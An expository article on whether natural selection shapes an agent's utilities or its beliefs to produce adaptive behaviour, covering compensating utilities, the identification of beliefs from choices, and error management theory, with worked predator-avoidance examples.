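# Whether Evolution Shapes Utilities or Beliefs to Produce Adaptive Behaviour

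## Fitness, utility and belief

Natural selection favours organisms whose behaviour leads them to leave more offspring. Economists and many biologists treat the behaviour of an agent, such as an animal or a person, as depending on both how much it wants each possible outcome (its utilities) and how likely it thinks each outcome is (its beliefs). Errors in either can lead an agent to act badly, but errors in both can offset each other. It is therefore an open question whether selection shapes utilities or beliefs to make behaviour adaptive, and whether agents might have false beliefs, or want things other than offspring, because the combination leads them to act well. Economists have studied the evolution of preferences since the 1970s. Philosophers know the problem mainly from a dispute over whether evolved minds are reliable, and behavioural ecologists face it whenever they describe what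 a foraging animal "knows".

Fitness, throughout, means reproductive success: the number of offspring an individual leaves. In some economic models a material payoff stands in for it.

### A choice among predators

Okasha's *The Evolution of Bayesian Updating* gives the example of an animal foraging where there may be a snake, a leopard or no predator. The animal can stay put and feed, climb a tree, or flee. The table shows the number of offspring from each action in each case, with the probability of each case at the top of its column.

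| | No predator (1/2) | Snake (1/3) | Leopard (1/6) | Expected offspring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 10 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Climb | 5 | 4 | 0 | 3.83 |
| Flee | 6 | 1 | 2 | 3.67 |

The last column shows the sum of each payoff multiplied by its probability. For staying put this is 10 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/3 + 0 × 1/6 = 5, the highest of the three, so animals that stay put will on average leave the most offspring.

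Nothing so far concerns the animal's mind. Suppose now that it chooses by the same arithmetic, but with numbers of its own. Its beliefs are the probabilities on which it bases the choice. Its utility function is the set of values, one for each outcome, that take the place of the offspring counts. The sum it computes for each action is that action's expected utility, and it takes the action with the highest sum. If its beliefs match the real frequencies and its utilities match the offspring counts, it stays put. (Doubling every utility, or adding the same amount to each, would change no choice.)

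Suppose a perfectly reliable signal tells the animal whether a predator is near, but not which kind. After an alarm, the probability of a snake is 2/3 and of a leopard 1/3, so climbing brings 8/3 expected offspring and fleeing 4/3. An animal that feeds when all is safe and climbs at an alarm can expect 6.33 offspring overall. One that ignores the signal can expect 5, and one that flees at every alarm, to guard against the worst case, can expect 5.67. Okasha proves that, in general, no rule for turning signals into actions does better than taking, for each signal, the action with the highest expected payoff given that signal. A rule's total expected payoff is a sum with one term for each signal, so maximising every term maximises the total. The result assumes that expected number of offspring determines evolutionary success, which holds in large populations whose members run their risks independently,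 but can fail when a drought or a hard winter strikes everyone at once.

An animal with correct beliefs and correct utilities will follow the best rule, and Okasha thinks it plausible that selection would favour both. But an animal can behave well without both being correct.

### Why behaviour underdetermines belief and desire

The next examples keep the world the same but change the animal's beliefs or utilities, starting with cases where there is no warning signal. A misinformed animal has the right utilities but assigns probabilities of 0.75 to a leopard, 0.10 to a snake and 0.15 to no predator. It values fleeing at 2.5 and staying put at 1.5, so it flees. A fearful animal has the right probabilities but dreads predators, and assigns −10 to every outcome marked 0 in the table. It values staying put at 0 and fleeing still at 3.67, so it also flees.

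When two animals run, an observer can explain either one's flight equally well by saying that it believes a predator is likely or that it dreads predators. Each animal can expect 3.67 offspring instead of the 5 it could have had. Selection acts only through the offspring that behaviour produces, so it selects against both animals equally.

Suppose the misinformed animal also values undisturbed feeding at 20 instead of 10. It then values staying put at 20 × 0.15 = 3, which beats the 2.5 for fleeing, so it stays and gets the full 5. Its belief is badly wrong and its utilities are wrong, but neither error reduces its payoff in this choice.

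This repair fails if the warning signal returns. An alarm rules out undisturbed feeding, so the extra value the animal places on it no longer affects its choice. The animal still believes leopards are far more common than snakes, so it flees when it should climb. It can expect 5.67 offspring, compared with 6.33 for an animal with no faults, unless its utilities also change in a second place. How far a utility function can cancel a false belief depends on the exact conditions, including which choices the animal faces.

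The philosopher Alvin Plantinga bases a well-known argument on this loose connection between belief and behaviour. In *Evolution vs. Naturalism*, published in Christianity Today, he writes that selection favours adaptive behaviour, not true belief as such. In his example, retold by Fitelson and Sober (1998) in *Plantinga's Probability Arguments Against Evolutionary Naturalism*, a prehistoric hominid named Paul wants tigers to eat him but survives because his false beliefs happen to keep him out of their reach. Plantinga concludes that anyone who accepts both evolution and naturalism (roughly, atheism) has reason to doubt that human minds are reliable. One can reject that conclusion, as Fitelson and Sober do, and still accept the premise that many different pairs of belief and desire could produce the same adaptive act.

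### As-if minds and real ones

Is there any fact, then, about whether an animal is misinformed or fearful? That depends on what beliefs and utilities are.

On one reading, beliefs and utilities are a way of describing choices. Okasha explains that when an ecologist says a forager "knows" that a third of the food patches are good, the ecologist usually means only that the animal behaves as if it knew this. The idea is familiar in economics. The decision theorist Leonard Savage derived both probabilities and utilities from a person's choices among uncertain prospects, and Alger, in *Evolutionarily stable preferences* (2022), calls utility maximisation simply a mathematical tool for describing behaviour. If two sets of probabilities and utilities imply the same choice in every possible situation, then on the as-if reading there is no further fact about which set is correct. Some animals may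 have no beliefs in any stronger sense. A rule such as "at this signal run, otherwise stay" can carry out the best policy without any internal representation of the world, and it makes little sense to ask whether selection shaped the beliefs or the utilities of an animal that runs on such rules.

The other reading takes them to be real parts of a mind. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, defend what they call substantive utility, meaning measurable brain activity that drives choice rather than merely reflecting it. Spurrett (2018), in *The Descent of Preferences*, argues that such states would evolve because they are efficient. An organism with many possible actions must weigh returns in food, water, rest and mating against the energy, time and danger involved, while its needs and surroundings keep changing. Inner states that represent the value of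 the options let it compare them. Spurrett expects selection to favour such states where the environment varies in ways that matter to the organism and the organism can respond in many different ways, and he thinks that some insects probably have them. He says that his argument is conditional, because such states take resources to produce and process, and no organism represents the value of its options completely or consistently.

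Even if Spurrett is right, it doesn't follow that selection can adjust beliefs and utilities separately. The states he describes represent *expected* values, which already combine the likelihood of an outcome with its worth by multiplying them. An animal might have real preferences of this kind but no belief that could change while its utilities stayed the same.

According to Robson and Robalino, we should expect utilities and beliefs to have different origins because it is efficient for an animal to inherit its utilities and learn its probabilities. They compare evolution to the owner of a firm and the individual to its manager, who knows the day-to-day business better. Where to find food this season is local information that goes out of date too quickly for selection to build in a response to it. The fact that a balanced diet is good for an animal holds for many generations, but a single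 animal has too little experience to discover it.

If minds do work this way, an observer could tell the misinformed animal from the fearful one after both had foraged long enough to learn how rare leopards are. The misinformed animal would lower its estimate of the odds and begin to stay put, while the fearful animal, whose estimate was already correct, would keep running. The test works only if the misinformed animal can learn the truth, which some agents cannot do.

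### From trait to choice to fitness

Classical evolutionary game theory is the mathematical study of selection among behaviours whose success depends on what others do. It does not model minds. Each individual has a fixed strategy, and strategies that produce more offspring spread. The indirect evolutionary approach, which most economists trace to work by Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari in 1992, adds a mind between inheritance and behaviour. In Alger's description, individuals inherit their preferences, the preferences determine what they choose, and the choices determine their evolutionary success. Selection therefore acts on preferences only through the behaviour they produce.

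Choices form a Nash equilibrium when nobody would prefer to change their own choice, given what the others are doing. Economists commonly use Nash equilibrium to predict behaviour in the middle step. A trait is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone has it, a small group with a different trait cannot displace it. The group has to be small because a newcomer's success depends on whom it meets, and a rare newcomer almost always meets the established type.

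In one of Alger's examples, two people fish in the same lake, and the effort of each lowers the other's catch. A person who puts in effort x while the other puts in y has fitness (10 − y/2)x − x². If both care only about their own fitness, the Nash equilibrium is an effort of 4 each, which gives each a fitness of 16. A few spiteful people then appear, whose utility is their own fitness minus half of the other person's. Against an ordinary fisher, a spiteful one puts in about 4.52, and the ordinary fisher, who can see that the other is spiteful, cuts back to about 3.87. The spiteful fisher ends up with a fitness of about 16.02. Spiteful people therefore do slightly better than everyone else while they are rare, and they spread, so a utility function that equals fitness is not evolutionarily stable here.

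The spiteful fisher gains only because the other person recognises the spite and gives way. When people cannot observe each other's preferences, according to *Smart Transformations* (2015), the indirect approach "leads to no new results" beyond those of selection on behaviour. Utility diverges from fitness in this example even though nobody at the lake believes anything false. An agent's odd wants therefore do not, by themselves, show that those wants correct a mistaken belief.

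The same three steps work when the inherited trait is a way of forming beliefs. In He and Libgober's *Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability* (2020, revised 2025), each individual inherits a model, which is a set of beliefs it can entertain. It adopts whichever belief in the set best fits its experience, acts on that belief, and earns a payoff. One model is stable against another if its holders earn at least as much on average when the other model's holders are few. A model is misspecified when the set leaves out the truth, so any belief its holder can reach is false. If the misinformed animal had inherited a model on which leopards are present at least three times in four, a lifetime of counting would lower its estimate to three in four but no further.

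Learning cannot correct that animal's behaviour, but selection could, through either of two mutations. One would widen the animal's model to include the true frequency of leopards, and the other would raise the value it places on undisturbed feeding. Without a warning signal, each mutation leads to 5 offspring, so selection favours neither over the other. With the signal, the better model leads to 6.33 offspring and the higher value on feeding to 5.67, so selection favours the better model if both mutations occur.

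They may not both occur, which is Fitelson and Sober's reply to Plantinga. Selection acts only on variants that actually arise. Zebras have no machine guns to use against lions because that trait was never available, however useful it would have been. This weakens Plantinga's case, since nobody has shown that Paul's combination of errors was ever available to our ancestors. The same point applies to corrections, since a true belief could be the best remedy and still never arise.

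Some models assume an answer to whether selection shapes utilities or beliefs. *Misspecified beliefs and the evolution of peer pressure* (Pin and Rozzi, 2026) studies people who misjudge how much they gain from effort, and lets selection change only the weight they put on conforming to their peers. Under certain conditions, this weight settles at a level where people put in exactly the right effort while still misjudging what they gain from it. The weight that offsets the false belief prevails in this model because no mutant with a true belief can arise to compete with it. If both kinds of mutant could arise, it is not obvious whether selection would correct a fault in an agent's beliefs or utility directly, or adjust the other to compensate.

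## How a utility function can cancel a false belief, and when it cannot

An animal that overestimates its chance of meeting a leopard can still feed at the right times if it also overvalues undisturbed feeding, but this repair fails once the animal can hear an alarm. A more thorough repair is a compensating utility, which differs from fitness in just the way needed for an agent with a false belief to choose well. A formula for this utility covers every choice the agent might face, but it holds only under certain conditions. An animal with a compensating utility can also do worse after learning the truth.

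### Two errors that cancel

Suppose a predator is present with probability 0.1. If it is present, it catches any animal that stays put, and a caught animal loses 100 units of fitness. An animal that flees always escapes but loses 5 units from missed feeding, even if no predator is present. The expected loss from staying is 100 × 0.1 = 10 units, so the animal should flee. If the animal believes the probability is only 0.02, and its utilities match fitness, it calculates an expected loss of 2 units from staying, so it stays.

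The animal believes the predator is present with probability 0.02 instead of 0.1, and absent with probability 0.98 instead of 0.9. The animal would still choose correctly if outcomes with the predator present mattered five times as much to it, and outcomes with the predator absent mattered 0.9/0.98, or about 0.918, times as much.

| | Cost if predator present | Cost if no predator | Expected cost at a belief of 0.02 |
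|---|---|---|---|
| Stay, true utilities | 100 | 0 | 2 |
| Flee, true utilities | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Stay, corrected utilities | 500 | 0 | 10 |
| Flee, corrected utilities | 25 | 4.59 | 5 |

With the corrected utilities the animal arrives at 10 and 5, the same figures as an animal with no faults, and it flees.

For the general case, let p(s) be the true probability of a state s, q(s) the probability the agent gives it, and u(a,s) the fitness that action a brings in that state. The compensating utility is

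u′(a,s) = u(a,s) × p(s)/q(s).

When the agent weights each of these utilities by its belief, q(s) cancels:

Σ q(s) u′(a,s) = Σ q(s) u(a,s) p(s)/q(s) = Σ p(s) u(a,s).

The last sum is the action's true expected fitness. This holds for every action, so the agent ranks them as an agent with correct beliefs would. *Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2025) gives a slightly more general version, which also allows multiplying all the utilities by the same positive number or adding any constant to every outcome within a state. For example, adding 50 to the utilities of both staying and fleeing when a predator is there doesn't change the animal's choice, because it gets the 50 either way.

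The formula requires q(s) to be positive wherever p(s) is. An animal that is certain there are no predators gives zero weight to anything a predator might do, so its dread of capture can't affect its choice. It might still flee if it disliked staying put, but then it would flee just as readily from safe places. Any false belief short of certainty can be offset in principle, though the utilities required may be extreme. If the animal put the chance of a predator at one in a million, capture would need a disutility of 10 million.

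A belief can be misspecified without ruling out any event. The animal that could never assign leopards a probability below three in four still considered a snake or no predator possible, so a utility function could offset its error exactly.

### Clues that the animal reads correctly, and clues that it misreads

Most animals have more information than the overall frequency of predators. Suppose the animal spends half its visits in tall grass, where the chance of a predator is 0.18, and half on open ground, where it is 0.02. The average chance is still 0.1. The best policy is to flee from tall grass and stay on open ground, for an average loss of (5 + 2)/2 = 3.5 per visit.

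Bayes' rule is the standard method for revising a probability given new evidence. The agent multiplies its initial probability for each state (its prior) by the probability of the evidence in that state, then rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose the animal starts from 0.02 instead of 0.1 but knows how strongly tall grass is associated with predators. Its estimate rises to about 0.039 in tall grass and falls to about 0.004 on open ground. Both estimates are much too low, but with the corrected utilities the animal flees whenever its estimate is above about 0.0096, so it makes the right choice in both places.

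This is no accident of the numbers. Write l(e|s) for the probability of evidence e in state s. The true probability of the state given the evidence is p(s)l(e|s)/P(e), where P(e) is how often the evidence really occurs. The agent's estimate is q(s)l(e|s)/Q(e), where Q(e) is how often the agent expected it. With the compensating utility, the agent's expected utility for an action is

Σ q(s|e) u′(a,s) = [P(e)/Q(e)] × Σ p(s|e) u(a,s).

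The fraction in front is the same for every action, so it cannot change their order. The same holds for any further evidence.

The formula also corrects the behaviour of the animal that overestimated leopards. It multiplies the value of every outcome by 10/3 where there is a snake or no predator, and by 2/9 where there is a leopard. After an alarm, the animal values climbing at 1.57 and fleeing at 0.78, so it climbs. The earlier correction failed because it changed only one of the nine values. Every compensated pair of belief and utility produces the same policy as the correct pair.

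The proof assumes that l(e|s) is the same for the agent as for the world, so it fails if the agent is wrong about what the evidence means. Suppose the animal thinks that tall grass has nothing to do with predators, so its estimate stays at 0.02 everywhere. To choose correctly in tall grass, it would have to multiply the loss from capture by 0.18/0.02 = 9, raising it from 100 to 900. On open ground, where its estimate is right, the loss should stay at 100. In general, the correction is now p(s|e)/q(s|e), which varies with the evidence, but a utility function that depends only on actions and states cannot. Since tall grass and open ground look equally dangerous to this animal, the best it can do is flee from both, for an average loss of 5 per visit instead of 3.5. It could do better if it disliked tall grass for its own sake, and this is one reason why selection might build in such desires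 when animals misread evidence.

Changes in utilities can do more to correct milder misreadings of evidence. An animal may react too weakly to evidence but still give a higher estimate wherever the danger is higher. For a single choice between fleeing and staying, a change in utilities can then lower the estimate at which the animal flees, so that it flees when it should. If the downside of fleeing changed, the animal would need a different correction.

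### Why correcting one fault can make things worse

Suppose the animal with corrected utilities learns the true probabilities, both in tall grass and on open ground, while its utilities stay the same. At a risk of r, its expected loss of utility is 500r if it stays and 25r + 4.59(1 − r) if it flees, so it flees at any risk above about 0.01. But fleeing increases its expected fitness only if 100r is more than 5, that is, if the risk is above 0.05. On open ground, where the risk is 0.02, the animal now flees and loses 5 units of fitness, whereas its expected loss from staying is only 2.

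The table gives the average cost per visit for each combination.

| | False belief | True belief |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected utilities | 3.5 | 5 |
| True utilities | 10 | 3.5 |

The animal with a false belief and true utilities does worst, because it stays put even in tall grass.

If a whole population has the false belief and the compensating utilities, selection will act against a mutation that corrects only the belief, and even more strongly against one that corrects only the utilities. A mutant with both corrections would do no better than its neighbours. The compensating utilities are a second-best adaptation, a trait that is optimal only because some other fault remains, and they can help to keep that fault in place. How strongly they do so depends on how much the danger varies. If the risk were 0.1 everywhere, an animal with the compensating utilities would flee whether its belief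 was true or false, so selection would favour neither belief.

Tall grass is evidence about whether a predator is present now. It multiplies the animal's odds and the true odds by the same factor, so the ratio between them stays the same and the utilities still compensate for it. Long experience of how often predators appear does harm because it corrects the animal's odds while the utilities still compensate for the old error. If animals inherit their utilities and learn their probabilities, as Robson and Robalino argue, exact compensation should last only for beliefs that learning cannot correct.

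### Why choices alone do not reveal beliefs

Decision theorists know the exchange formula as an obstacle to measuring people's beliefs. Savage's theorem starts from a person's preferences among acts, each of which assigns an outcome to every possible state. If the preferences satisfy certain axioms, a single set of probabilities and (up to a choice of scale) a single utility function represent them. Karni (2008), in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, objects that the probabilities are unique only because Savage's method adopts the convention that an outcome has the same utility in every state, which no choice can test. The corrected animal violates this assumption, because losing 5 units of feeding lowers its utility by 25 when a predator is present and by 4.59 when none is.

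Economists call the utility of an outcome state-dependent when it varies like this. Jacques Drèze was writing about the problem by 1961. In *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, Karni and Schmeidler found that even within Savage's framework, the probabilities are not unique if utility may depend on events.

Tsakas gives the example of a woman whose paralysed husband may recover within the year. She is indifferent about paying $10,000 for insurance that pays $100,000 if he does not recover. If a dollar is worth the same to her either way, she must think his chance of recovery is 0.9. If a dollar is worth twice as much to her when he is well, the same indifference implies that she thinks his chance is about 0.82. An observer cannot tell from her insurance choices which belief she holds.

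The economist Robert Aumann put a similar case to Savage by letter. Savage replied that the problem was serious, but wrote, "I am willing to live with it until something better comes along". He also suggested including the state in the description of the outcome, so that "$50 and the operation has failed" and "$50 and the operation has succeeded" would count as different outcomes. Baccelli (2017), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, points out that this requires people to have preferences about impossible acts, such as one that guarantees "$50 and the operation has succeeded" even if the operation fails.

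Baccelli also describes a husband who would care about nothing if his wife died. He would refuse to stake a cent on her death at any odds, just like a husband who was sure that she would live. A state has no effect on an agent's choices if the agent gives it zero probability, as with the animal that is certain there are no predators, or if all the outcomes in it have the same utility, as with the husband who would care about nothing.

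According to Tsakas, we don't need to know which description is correct to predict which insurance the woman will buy, but we do to predict whether she will book a holiday for next summer. Karni cites a result on insurance for people whose own conduct affects the risk. An insurer may describe a customer's present choices perfectly with the wrong probabilities and utilities, but then wrongly predict what the customer will want after new information arrives, so it may offer a policy that the customer accepts but that gives the wrong incentives.

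Elliott's *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* opposes the as-if reading, holding that descriptions can imply the same preferences without being psychologically equivalent. *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors*, a paper on the theory of the brain, cites a theorem that any admissible decision rule (roughly, one that no other rule beats in every situation) is the best rule for at least one pair of prior and cost function. It proposes treating cost functions as priors, so that everything selection builds into an animal would count as a belief. This may be a convenient way to model brains, but being able to describe all wants as beliefs is not evidence that selection works on beliefs.

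### A framework in which the two are never quite separate

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a different theory, for which the mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied the axioms. In this theory, the same preferences can fit different combinations of probabilities and utilities, even without state-dependent utilities. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, traces this to the preferences each theory starts from. Savage's theory requires preferences about every assignment of outcomes to states, including ones nobody could arrange, such as fine weather tomorrow if a coin lands heads. Jeffrey's requires only preferences between propositions, such as "I have a swim with friends", with the probabilities the agent already gives them. The utility of a proposition is the average utility of the ways it could be true, weighted by how likely each would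 be if it were true. Jeffrey's theory therefore has less information from which to determine probabilities and utilities.

Bolker (1967), in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability*, restates the theorem that says how much freedom is left. Let μ be the probabilities and U the utilities, on a scale where a proposition that is bound to be true has utility 0. Apart from a change of scale, the same preferences also fit

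μ′ = μ(1 + cU) and U′ = U/(1 + cU)

for any number c that keeps the probability of every possible proposition positive. The product of probability and utility is the same before and after, and U′ rises whenever U does, so the order of preference stays the same.

Demski's *Probability is real and value is complex* illustrates this with a traveller at a fork, who may be in either of two equally likely worlds. In Left World, the left path leads to a golden city and the right path to bandits. In Right World, the right path leads to a pleasant village and the left path to a swamp. The table shows the original numbers and the numbers after setting c to −1/2.

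| | Probability | Utility | New probability | New utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left path, Left World | 0.25 | 1 | 0.125 | 2 |
| Left path, Right World | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.3125 | −0.4 |
| Right path, Left World | 0.25 | −1 | 0.375 | −0.67 |
| Right path, Right World | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.67 |

The traveller prefers the left path on both sets of numbers, by 0.25 to −0.25 on the first and 0.29 to −0.22 on the second. On the second set, taking the left path is evidence of being in Right World and raises its probability from 0.5 to 0.71. Demski accepts that this correlation is weird, but the more extreme stakes in Left World offset it.

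This freedom is narrower than in the exchange formula, where the ratio p(s)/q(s) can differ from state to state in any way. Here one number controls every change, and a proposition gains or loses probability according to how good it is. The freedom disappears if utility has neither an upper nor a lower limit, because any c other than 0 would then make some probability negative. Broome notes that neither Bolker nor Jeffrey gives an intuitive account of what such preferences would be like.

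### Telling a false belief from an unusual desire

A single clue about the present situation cannot separate the two accounts, because a utility function that exactly cancels a false belief still does so after the clue arrives. Lu (2019), in *Bayesian Identification*, proves that an observer can recover both beliefs and state-dependent utilities from how often people make each choice under two levels of information, one strictly more informative than the other. The proposed uses include finding bias in hiring, loan approvals and medical advice. According to Tsakas, the method uses the frequency of the observed choices to infer how often the agent expects each signal. This is a problem when the suspected fault is a false prior, because an agent with one will usually expect the wrong frequencies. For example, the animal with a prior of 0.02 expects tall grass on 46 per cent of its visits but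 finds it on 50 per cent.

New options are a better test of whether utilities can cancel a false belief, because selection can adjust utilities only for outcomes that earlier generations met. Suppose a thicket appears in which the animal can hide. Hiding brings a loss of 1 if there is no predator and a loss of 80, through injury, if there is one. At the true overall risk of 0.1, the expected loss is 8.9, so fleeing is better. If the correction to the animal's utilities extends to injuries, the animal values these losses at 0.92 and 400. Its expected loss at its believed risk of 0.02 is then also 8.9, and it flees. If the correction covers only the outcomes of staying and fleeing, its expected loss is 2.58 and it hides.

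Changing the stakes can show that a repair is only approximate. Selection might have exaggerated only the loss from capture, raising it to 522 and leaving the loss from fleeing at its true value of 5. The animal then flees at the same estimated risk as before, about 0.0096, and makes all the same choices between fleeing and staying. Now suppose that fleeing means abandoning a rich find, so that the loss from fleeing is 50. Fleeing is then worthwhile only if the real risk is above 0.5, but this animal flees once the real risk reaches 0.37. An animal with fully corrected utilities would choose correctly at these stakes and any others, so changing the stakes would not reveal its false belief.

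Baccelli describes a person whose bets do reveal his utilities in this way. A husband thinks his wife has an even chance of dying in an operation, and he would become more cautious about money if she died. He is offered a bet either on her death or on an event that has a probability of 1/10 and can happen only if she lives. He prefers to bet on the second event when the prize is $100, but on her death when the prize is $9. An observer who inferred his beliefs from his bets would conclude that he had changed his mind about which event was more likely.

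*A task-invariant prior explains trial-by-trial active avoidance behaviour across gain and loss* compared people's choices in a task about gains and a task about losses. A model that gave each person the same prior in both tasks fitted their choices better than one that gave them a separate prior for each task. This is some evidence that the prior is stable within a person, as a belief would be, although a distortion of utility that was the same in both tasks could produce the same pattern.

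A more direct test is to tell people the probabilities. People who believe that the risk is 0.03 should stay put if their utilities match fitness, and flee if they have the animal's corrected utilities. Baccelli describes a general method that Edi Karni and David Schmeidler built on this idea. A person's ordinary choices reveal, for each state, the product of its probability and the utility of each outcome in it. The person then chooses between imaginary lotteries over outcomes such as "$50 and the operation has succeeded". Because the experimenter supplies the probabilities in these lotteries, the choices reveal the utilities alone. Dividing the products by the utilities gives the person's own probabilities. The method assumes that people have the same tastes in the imaginary choices as in the real ones. It also depends on preferences that nobody can act on, though Baccelli argues that any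 complete solution must go beyond actual choices in a similar way.

Tsakas tries to infer a person's belief about one event from ordinary bets on another. Suppose the paralysed man has an even chance of receiving a new drug or a placebo in a trial. Once his wife knows whether he has recovered, she has no reason to care which he got, so her bets on whether he got the drug reveal her beliefs about it. Say she puts the chance that he had the drug at 0.8 if he recovers and 0.4 if he does not. These average to the known 0.5 only if she puts his overall chance of recovery at 0.25. She must then believe that he has a 0.10 chance of recovering on the placebo, and so without the drug. The method still assumes, among other things, that she has no stake in the treatment itself and that she accepts the even chance, but these assumptions are easier to defend than the assumption that she values money equally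 whether or not he recovers.

Drèze's own approach was to study agents who can influence the state, because their choices depend on how far they think they can change the odds. Baccelli objects that this does not help with someone like the husband, who cannot influence the operation. Choices may also reveal more when agents do not maximise expected utility. A change in utility can cancel a change in belief because an expected-utility maximiser multiplies the two. Mononen, in *State Dependent Utility and Ambiguity*, finds that choices often identify both uniquely when agents do not follow that rule. Tsakas notes that the problem disappears in some of these models but persists in others.

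Since experimenters cannot ask an animal to imagine a lottery, they can instead train it where the risk is known until its behaviour stops changing, and then measure the level of risk at which it flees. If it flees at a risk of 0.03, its utilities do not match fitness, provided that the training actually changed its beliefs.

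## Costly and cheap mistakes: is the bias in the belief or in the choice?

A prey animal can flee when there is no predator, which is a false alarm, or stay when there is one, which is a miss. It loses part of a meal to a false alarm, but a miss can kill it. The psychologists Martie Haselton and Daniel Nettle set out error management theory in a 2006 article, *The Paranoid Optimist*. According to the theory, when one kind of mistake has consistently done more harm than the other, selection favours making more of the less harmful kind. Psychologists have used the theory to explain why people expect approaching sounds to arrive sooner than they do, and why men seem to overestimate women's sexual interest in them.

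An animal that often flees from nothing may be overestimating the danger, or it may be estimating the danger correctly and fleeing even when the risk is low. The dispute over error management theory is about whether selection produces the overestimate or the readiness to flee at low risk.

### The risk at which an animal should flee

Let C be the net cost of a false alarm, meaning what the animal loses by fleeing instead of staying when there is no predator. Let M be the net cost of a miss, meaning what it loses by staying instead of fleeing when there is one. If the probability of a predator is p, staying costs pM on average and fleeing costs (1 − p)C. The animal should flee when pM is greater than (1 − p)C, that is, when

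p > C/(C + M).

For the animal in the tall grass, C is 5 and M is 95 (the 100 units it loses if caught, minus the 5 it loses by fleeing), so the threshold is 0.05, as before. At a risk of 0.06 it should flee every time, even though there will be nothing to flee from in 94 of every 100 cases.

If both mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold is 1/2. It falls to 1/3 when a miss is twice as harmful as a false alarm, to 1/5 when it is four times as harmful, and to 1/100 when it is 99 times as harmful. *The Subtleties of Error Management* (McKay and Efferson, 2010) points out that the first small differences in harm lower the threshold the most, so frequent false alarms can be worthwhile even when the stakes are not life and death.

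A person can favour the less harmful mistake without holding a false belief. McKay and Efferson imagine a film star who has so much to gain from success, and so little to lose from a slap in the face, that he should approach any woman who has more than a 1 per cent chance of welcoming him. If he correctly believes that the chance is 2 per cent for each woman he meets, he will approach them all and can expect 98 per cent to reject him. The same principle applies to a winnower, a machine with no beliefs that separates grain from chaff with a blast of air. A farmer who would rather keep some chaff than lose grain sets the blower lower.

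### Belief or decision rule?

Haselton and Nettle present their theory as an account of cognitive bias, but they define adopting a belief as "behaving or reasoning as if the corresponding proposition were true". By that definition, an animal that flees at a risk of 0.06 has adopted the belief that a predator is there, even if it puts the chance at exactly 0.06. Popular accounts contain the same ambiguity. According to *Making the right mistakes*, ProSocial World's introduction to *The evolution of error* (Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues, 2013), biases can improve our decisions because we sometimes think sticks are snakes but rarely that snakes are sticks. However, a walker who steps around a stick may believe it is a snake, or may think it is probably a stick but not worth the risk of checking.

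McKay and Efferson distinguish two meanings of "bias". In the strict senses they use, a person has a behavioural bias if she makes one kind of mistake more often than the other, and a cognitive bias if her beliefs differ systematically from those that Bayes' rule would give her. Hahn and Harris (2014) also treat this distinction between biased decisions and biased beliefs as fundamental. McKay and Efferson argue that if error management theory predicts only behavioural biases, it follows directly from expected utility theory and is not new. Its new claim would be that selection distorts beliefs because the distortion leads to better choices.

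That claim doesn't follow just because one mistake is more harmful than the other. An animal with accurate beliefs and a threshold of 0.05 already makes the best trade between misses and false alarms. If its beliefs also doubled the odds of a predator, it would allow for the greater harm of a miss twice. It would start to flee at a true risk of about 0.026, and the extra flights would do more harm than good on average. McKay and Efferson make the same objection to Haselton and Nettle's argument about men. A man who thinks that every woman wants him will miss no opportunities, but he will waste effort on women who don't. A man with accurate beliefs could pursue exactly the chances worth taking.

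The standard for an unbiased belief is also disputed. Haselton and Nettle propose that an unbiased judge adopts a belief when the evidence is more likely if the belief is true than if it is false. McKay and Efferson reply that this works only if the two possibilities were equally likely to begin with. In the earlier example, 90 per cent of the animal's encounters with predators happen in tall grass, but only 46 per cent of its safe visits do. By Haselton and Nettle's standard, an unbiased animal in tall grass would therefore believe that a predator is present, even though 82 per cent of visits to tall grass are safe.

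### When a distorted belief would help

A distorted belief can be useful if it makes up for another fault in the animal. Suppose the animal flees only when it thinks a predator is more likely than not, and selection can't change this rule. With accurate beliefs it would stay in the tall grass, where the risk is 0.18, and lose 18 units on average instead of 5. The best remedy is a belief that multiplies the true odds by M/C, which is 19. The animal then puts the risk at 0.81 in tall grass and 0.28 on open ground, so it flees from the grass and feeds in the open, as it should. Here a false belief corrects a fault in how the animal chooses, which is the exchange between utility and belief in the other direction.

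The distorted belief works for only one ratio of losses between a miss and a false alarm. If fleeing means abandoning a rich find worth 50 units, both mistakes carry a net loss of 50, and accurate beliefs would be best even with the fixed rule. The animal with the distorted belief still runs from the tall grass and loses 50, when it would have lost 18 on average by staying. An animal that could lower its threshold when the possible losses justified it would do better in both cases. It is also unclear why the rule would be harder for selection to change than the belief. If animals inherit their utilities and learn their probabilities, as Robson and Robalino argue, one would expect the reverse.

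Limited processing is a more plausible constraint. An animal may be unable to represent probabilities, and may only register "predator" or "no predator" and flee in the first case. The harm done by each kind of mistake then has to affect how the animal classifies what it sees, because it cannot weigh that harm later. It should register "predator" in tall grass, even though it will be wrong 82 per cent of the time. If registering "predator" only makes the animal flee, this state is hard to distinguish from a sensitive trigger. It looks more like a belief if the animal also uses it to decide where to nest or whether to warn its young, but then a classification that suits one decision will mislead the animal in others.

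McKay and Efferson accept an argument of this kind. In their example, an animal must estimate when an approaching object will reach it. An accurate estimate is best, because the animal can still choose to get ready early. But if its estimates are going to be wrong, it does better to expect the object too soon than too late. They suggest that accurate beliefs might require too much neural circuitry, or that one general system might have to serve many tasks and do some of them badly. The second suggestion is hard to reconcile with the common view among evolutionary psychologists that the mind consists of specialised modules, because selection could then tune each module separately. Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues (2013), in *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases*, are more favourable to distorted beliefs, and hold that a cognitive bias can be optimal although a bias in outcomes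 is not. But they too think that the theory needs to explain how the mechanisms behind behaviour constrain what can evolve.

Speed is another possible reason. An animal that flees before it has finished looking may escape a predator that would have caught a more careful one. But this favours a fast response, which need not affect what the animal believes. McKay and Dennett (2009), in *The Evolution of Misbelief*, borrow the philosopher Tamar Gendler's word "alief" for states that set off a response automatically, whatever the person believes. For example, visitors to the glass-floored walkway over the Grand Canyon may tremble even though they don't believe they are in danger.

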